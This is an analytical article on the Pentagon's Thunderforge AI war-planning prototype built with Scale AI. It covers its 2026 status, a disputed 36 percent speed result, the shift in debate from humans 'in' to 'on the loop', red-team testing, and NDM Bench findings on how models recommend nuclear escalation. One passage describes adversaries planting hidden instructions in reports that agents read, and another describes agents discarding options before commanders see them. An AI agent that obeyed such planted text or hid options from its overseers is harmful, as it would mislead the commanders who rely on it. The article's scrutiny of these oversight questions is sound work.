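Descriptions from 2025 also make the system sound closer to live operations than it was. Defense One wrote that Thunderforge would help commanders by turning sensor data into usable information. Stephenson said more cautiously that the command was using an LLM to assess courses of action and "eventually" wanted it to help follow "what's going on in the fight". In January 2026 Scale AI wrote that feeding live sensor data into planning was "not yet a capability", though its version of the living plan would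 need it.

### Where the project stood in 2026

As of early December 2026, DIU does not appear to have announced a production contract for Thunderforge or its expansion to a third command. In its January paper, Scale called the project a prototype and reported that testing was "underway" at the two original commands. It described planning agents as "even more nascent" than the agents it builds for monitoring sensors. Later in the paper, however, Scale told the Pentagon that agentic systems were mature and "ready for immediate use". The cautious description is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and does less to help Scale sell its products.

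*U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026), Paparo's annual statement to the Senate that April, did not mention Thunderforge. He wrote that the command had made significant advances in AI over two years, and he named a logistics tool it developed with DIU and two systems it developed with the Defense Intelligence Agency. He was giving examples in an unclassified document, so the omission doesn't prove much. But he was also asking Congress for support, and a planning system that had already worked well in his headquarters would have been a natural example.

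By the autumn, descriptions of Thunderforge had become more confident. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a Breaking Defense item that said the two commands were using agents "deployed" through Thunderforge to speed up planning and simulation. The item promotes an eBook by Scale, and "deployed" could mean anything from a trial account to daily use. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook, offers "real-world results" from the same two commands. It mentions neither a production contract nor a new command, though an advertisement would be a good place to mention either. No public account describes a staff using Thunderforge to plan an actual operation.

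It may be too early to draw conclusions from this. Scale AI writes that a pilot takes two years or more to become a program of record, which has its own stable funding in the Pentagon's budget. In December 2026, Thunderforge was only 21 months past its award. Commands can also buy Scale's products through the CDAO agreement, so the technology could spread without a production contract from DIU.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been moving faster with other companies' systems. Every combatant command already uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts military data on a digital map and helps staffs select targets. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense set out to make it a program of record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that Palantir lists "AI-enabled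 deliberate planning" among Maven's functions, so a command that wants help with planning may already have some of it in Maven.

In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The CDAO leads it with EUCOM, Southern Command and INDOPACOM, by then called US Pacific Command. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* credits Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, and doesn't mention Scale. Agent Network is mostly about targeting, but the Pentagon's AI website, ai.mil, describes its range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The site also lists a separate AI-enabled simulation project, Ender's Foundry. Together, the two projects include much of the work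 that DIU planned for Thunderforge in 2024, at the same two headquarters, EUCOM and Pacific Command.

Special Operations Command, another combatant command, also chose a different company. In October 2026, it gave Smack Technologies an agreement for an AI prototype to improve joint campaigning, according to *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Vincent, 2026).

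## The 2026 test result, the promises of human oversight, and the objections

Only one performance figure for Scale's planning agents has become public. In October 2026 *Media Monitor* repeated a claim from Breaking Defense's item about the Scale eBook. According to that claim, planning teams using the agents in independent testing finished mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps, 36 percent faster, and their work was at least as good as that of control groups.

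The control groups make this result better evidence than most claims about speed in this field, which tend to compare a tool with a rough estimate of how long the job used to take. Controlled comparisons are rare. In June 2026, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare—Wargaming and Experimentation* acknowledged that AI wargaming had produced promising pilots "but too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

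It is hard to judge how reliable the figure is. The public advertising describes the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". It doesn't give the number of teams, the scenario, the scoring method or the name of the software, although it presents the result alongside Thunderforge. If there were three teams on each side, one unusually quick team leader could produce a gap of this size. The scoring method matters just as much, because a grader who checks whether a mission analysis is complete and clear might give full marks to one that wrongly assumes the island's pier survived the typhoon.

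In an advertisement for the same eBook, Scale AI promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%", a much bigger claim than a 36 percent improvement in mission analysis alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff needs 40 days for the whole process and spends ten of them on mission analysis. Cutting mission analysis by 36 percent would save 3.6 days, or 9 percent of the total, while cutting the whole process by 36 percent would save 14.4 days. For a contingency plan that takes 24 months, of which mission analysis takes one, cutting mission analysis by 36 percent would save 1.5 percent of the total. Even the smaller claim is ambiguous, because a team that does 36 percent more work per day needs only about 26 percent less time.

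If the staff notice the shallow pier during mission analysis on day three, they avoid redoing their courses of action on day thirty, so the true time saving might exceed 9 percent. A hasty analysis would cause delays later. The gain also may not carry over to other steps, because the Marine students described earlier used their LLM tool most in mission analysis, which suggests that such tools help most there.

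Officials who use AI for related work also report uneven results. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in November that automated target recognition had proved useful. But he thought vendors had continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Mission analysis depends heavily on intelligence, but a tool can still shorten the work by finding documents and drafting text without replacing the analyst.

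### The cost of slow plans

Supporters answer that the present system is dangerous too. When DIU announced the award, Bryce Goodman said on the agency's blog that decades-old methods had created "a fundamental mismatch" with the speed of modern war (Breaking Defense, 2025). Scale executives Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that plans are often obsolete by the time they are printed, and that a war with China might not leave the United States even two days to plan. Scale AI cites small first-person-view drones, which spread so quickly in Ukraine that plans already in preparation failed to account for them.

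CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which Benjamin Jensen wrote with Matthew Strohmeyer of Scale, warns that China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. Large central staffs are vulnerable to these attacks, so the report favors smaller ones that use AI.

A planning tool should be judged against what a hurried staff does now. With two days and no simulator, the staff may test one course of action around a table and miss something important. A tool that lets it test five could leave it better off, even if the tool makes mistakes. This is a good reason to speed up simulation and the search for data, but a weaker reason to remove human approvals, since an officer can often approve a step in minutes and two days allow time for many approvals.

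### From "always under human oversight" to "on the loop"

When Scale AI announced Thunderforge in March 2025, it promised agents "always under human oversight". It didn't define the phrase, which could cover an officer who approves each step or one who occasionally checks a dashboard.

The next month, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) proposed a "human-on-the-loop framework" in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, with automated tools to help monitor the agents. They described agents that revise war plans overnight and recommend changes to humans in the morning, and insisted that planning at machine speed didn't have to put humans "off the loop". Tadross and Strohmeyer disclosed their commercial interest as Scale executives. Strohmeyer had praised the Pentagon's 2023 LLM tests while still in the Air Force.

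By January 2026 Scale was arguing against keeping commanders "in the loop". Tadross and Jonker called this a "fatal bottleneck", but they described it as "manually reviewing every data packet", which no theater commander does. Staff officers review the data, and the commander approves a course of action at the sixth step. Scale would keep that approval. In its January paper, it describes being on the loop as having "higher-level courses of action" presented for decision, and writes that "the commander still decides".

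In planning, the change mostly affects the work done below the commander. In a traditional staff, officers check the assumptions, set the simulator's inputs and throw out the weak options, and they can object to one another's work. Scale expects agents to take the first pass at many of these jobs while humans "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". If officers then see only the finished options, fewer people will have had a chance to notice the risks the commander is accepting.

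Scale's best examples of the need for speed come from air and missile defense. Systems such as Aegis and Patriot already engage incoming weapons faster than any human chain of command could, but a planning staff rarely faces a deadline measured in seconds.

The January paper also calls for finer distinctions than in, on or off the loop. Scale suggests that effects which are urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible may justify a lot of autonomy. Targeting individuals, fighting in cities and strategic actions that could escalate a conflict "will likely demand direct human decision, even at some cost in tempo". Scale leaves the cases in between open. It doesn't say where Thunderforge's tasks fall in this range, and they might fall in different places. A staff can correct a contingency plan for years before anyone acts on it, but choosing a course of action in a crisis with a nuclear power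 is among the decisions with the highest risk of escalation.

The emphasis shifted again in June, when Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Agentic Warfare* that "AI is unreliable without humans" and called for expert operators working "on and in the loop". A companion brief, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare—Evolving Doctrine*, urged the Pentagon to publish a concept defining how commanders, staffs and agents should decide and act together. Scale has promised a human role throughout, but the Pentagon still has to define much of that role.

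Scale considers it "inevitable" that machines will take over more of the chain from sensing to action. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, rejects that view and treats agentic warfare as a choice that law and policy can limit. It calls for systems built for oversight, auditability and intervention, much the same features Scale asks for. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, accepts that AI will keep speeding up war but argues that control depends on deliberately preserving human judgment and the ability to intervene.

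### Four layers of tests and two sets of rules

Scale AI writes that it tests its agents throughout their life, including with red teams that try to make them fail. It wants to know what an agent can do and also what it "might be willing to do". The tests cover four layers:

- The knowledge base, meaning the datasets and other material the agents work from, which needs basic security protections.
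- The underlying models, each with its own biases, weaknesses and tendency to misstate its reasoning.
- The agent harness, the software that runs the agents. Testers log every message, decision and change of state during a simulation run, and look for misbehavior and for attempts to hijack the agents.
- The monitoring and oversight system, including whether people can spot a problem, who has authority to act on it, and how an audit would reconstruct what happened.

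Testing the fourth layer is a good idea because human supervisors can fail too. Scale hasn't published results for any of the layers in Thunderforge.

The same paper gives an older example of useful test results. In 2020 the CDAO's predecessor tested computer vision for guarding military sites. The models were at least as accurate as human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The office therefore told sites that they could halve their guards by day and at night, but should bring in the maximum number at dawn and dusk and perhaps turn the system off. A planning staff would benefit from a similar guide to Thunderforge that lists the types of operation and question on which its answers tend to be wrong. Writing one would be much harder because testers can check whether an intruder was present, but the event a plan was written for may never happen.

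Scale admits that "standard metrics for AI reliability remain immature" and that most benchmarks test models in isolation, not as parts of a working system of agents. It also warns against treating a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as proof of how the model reached its answer. That warning is a reason to doubt the paper's claim elsewhere that chain-of-thought reasoning is among the features that make Scale's sensor-alerting system "a trusted partner".

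Scale writes that it must also comply with the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines. Both require worksheets for planning, development and deployment before release. But Scale released that paper on January 8, 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI memorandum the next day, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, also released in January, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

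The toolkit and the guidelines appear to be department policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive them. No public record shows whether it has done so for Thunderforge, or whether the two offices still enforce them in their old form. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* calls the Biden administration's AI risk rules "inadequate to begin with" and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

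The new strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum signed on June 5 repeated the deadline. If Thunderforge's models change on that schedule, a test result such as the 36 percent could soon apply to a system that the staff no longer uses. The memorandum made assurance (ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

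### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models make it more likely because their recommendations are articulate and precise. Their main example is the use of Claude through Palantir's Maven in the Iran war. Maven is a different system from Thunderforge, but a planning staff with a deadline would face the same temptation. They also fear the opposite, that operators who receive a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped may learn to distrust it and work around it.

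In its January paper, Scale AI warns that an enemy could hide instructions in a report or web page that an agent reads, and that a manipulated agent might produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo". To counter such attacks, the company recommends testing throughout a system's life, red teams, checks on where inputs came from, tight limits on what agents may do, and continuous monitoring. It also calls for better training so that officers can supervise agents, question their output, and recognize when agents are outside tested conditions. In another brief, *Agentic Warfare—The Humans are Central*, Scale AI argues that success depends on the people who team with the AI.

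The technical defenses should let fewer bad plans reach the staff, and training should help officers catch the rest, but the company sells its agents for the situations in which officers have the least time to check. The Pentagon could measure the problem by planting errors in some of the agents' plans and counting how many the staff catches, first with a day to review the plans and then with an hour. A 36 percent gain in speed would be much better evidence of the agents' value if the teams had also caught the planted errors.

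The Australian Army's research center has published a more basic objection to giving agents orders in everyday language. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone argues that such language is ambiguous and relies on context, whereas a programming language is explicit. Armies have worked around this for centuries with standard vocabulary, fixed order formats, and readback, in which the receiver repeats an order to confirm it. Freestone considers LLMs relatively safe for summaries, queries, and translation but advises against using them for tasks that need high trust or autonomous decisions.

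Part of this objection doesn't apply to Thunderforge's simulators, because they need exact inputs. But an agent still has to turn an ambiguous instruction like "get the supplies in before the patrol boats react" into those inputs. Readback would help here too. The agent could show the planner the hour it assumes the patrol boats will react, and wait for confirmation before starting a thousand runs.

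### Options the commander never sees

A commander who chooses among three courses of action may not know that an AI agent discarded a better fourth option. This objection is an inference from Scale's plans, and no critic appears to have published it about Thunderforge in particular. Jensen and colleagues envisage agents that debate new options among themselves, "with some rejected and some selected for forwarding to humans". The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* argues more generally that a commander's authority increasingly depends on understanding how AI frames the options.

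Human staffs also filter options before the commander sees them, and a system that tries thousands of variations may find some that a tired staff would have missed. But the commander can ask the J5 what it rejected, and the J2 may disagree with the answer, whereas agents that share a model may share its blind spots. Scale AI recommends mixing models from several sources, which should reduce this problem.

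An easy partial remedy would be to give the commander a page listing the main rejected options with a reason for each. Scale already logs agents' decisions when it tests them in simulations, so much of the material should exist. The page would omit any option that no agent generated, which is one reason to have people develop at least one course of action before they look at the system's.

### How models behave in wargames and crises

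NATO's Joint Warfare Centre ran an experimental wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* in November 2025. According to the center's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the AI first played a complete game alone, telling a coherent story but making "critical procedural failures". It then worked with human players and was good at teaching the rules but less accurate at applying them. For the third phase, the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better, though the center gave no figures. These results favor Thunderforge's basic design, which uses a simulator to handle movement and fuel instead of relying on an LLM to remember the rules.

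Scale and CSIS have worked together for several years to study how language models handle decisions about escalation, which is a different question from whether they follow rules. Their work includes a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, and their newest test has the most detailed numbers. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on December 3, experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, covering crisis escalation, arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation. The researchers tested eight frontier models on them and collected about 380,000 responses, an average of more than 300 for each model on each scenario.

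The models differed most on escalation, where the choices ranged from no action to the use of nuclear weapons. Some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 percent of the time, and others only 8 percent. Individual models also often changed their answers when the researchers asked the same escalation question five times. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts, with a range of 25 to 72 percent across models.

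Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed toward a nuclear strike had little effect. No model's rate moved by more than roughly 8 points, and for five of the eight the shift could have been chance.

These numbers don't show that the models are too aggressive, since the questions have no agreed correct answers. Scale AI says the benchmark can't determine whether the differences come from bias or from real differences between the scenarios. There might be sound reasons to expect North Korea to behave differently, and an agent that plays the adversary in a wargame should reflect them. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because Pacific Command and European Command might get different advice from the same model on the same question, and neither staff would know unless it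 asked several times.

The results apply only partly to Thunderforge. The benchmark tests models on set questions, and Scale itself considers such tests a poor guide to a deployed system of agents. Thunderforge adds simulators and human planners, but the simulators still need a judgment of how the other government will react. If a model supplies that judgment, its leanings will affect which plans look promising.

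Scale replies that AI should not make nuclear decisions and should "augment, not replace" human judgment. It concedes that AI may still shape the analysis that reaches decision-makers. It advises evaluators to repeat each question, shuffle the order of the answers, vary the country and check whether the list of options omits answers a model would have given, and planning staffs could adopt most of this advice immediately.

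### Scale as tester and seller

In February 2024 Scale AI announced that it would help the CDAO build a framework for testing LLMs. The company would write benchmarks for military uses, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, and put them on its own testing platform. The scores would help identify models ready for military work. A year later the company won the Thunderforge contract, and its production agreement for Donovan and other products is with the CDAO itself.

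The Washington Times (2025) reported the testing work and the Thunderforge award in the same article without alleging a conflict of interest. The objection is again an inference. Even without dishonesty, a company that helps write the tests can come to define good performance as whatever its own products do well. It also knows the tests better than its competitors do.

There are reasonable answers. Few organizations have as much experience testing LLMs as Scale, and the CDAO can overrule its contractor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for more benchmarks at the Pentagon and cites the collaboration as an example of public-private testing. Scale also publishes unflattering findings, such as those from the nuclear benchmark, though that benchmark covers frontier models in general and not Donovan or Thunderforge.

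However, the reviewers come from a small circle. In its January paper, Scale AI thanks past and present officials of DIU and the CDAO for "advice, counsel, and peer review", and Jensen, its partner at CSIS, for hosting a roundtable of experts. Naming the organization behind the 36 percent result would help Scale's case, because readers could judge how independent it is. CSET recommends that the CDAO pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. With such teams, Pacific Command and European Command could test Thunderforge on their own scenarios without relying on employees of the company that sells it.
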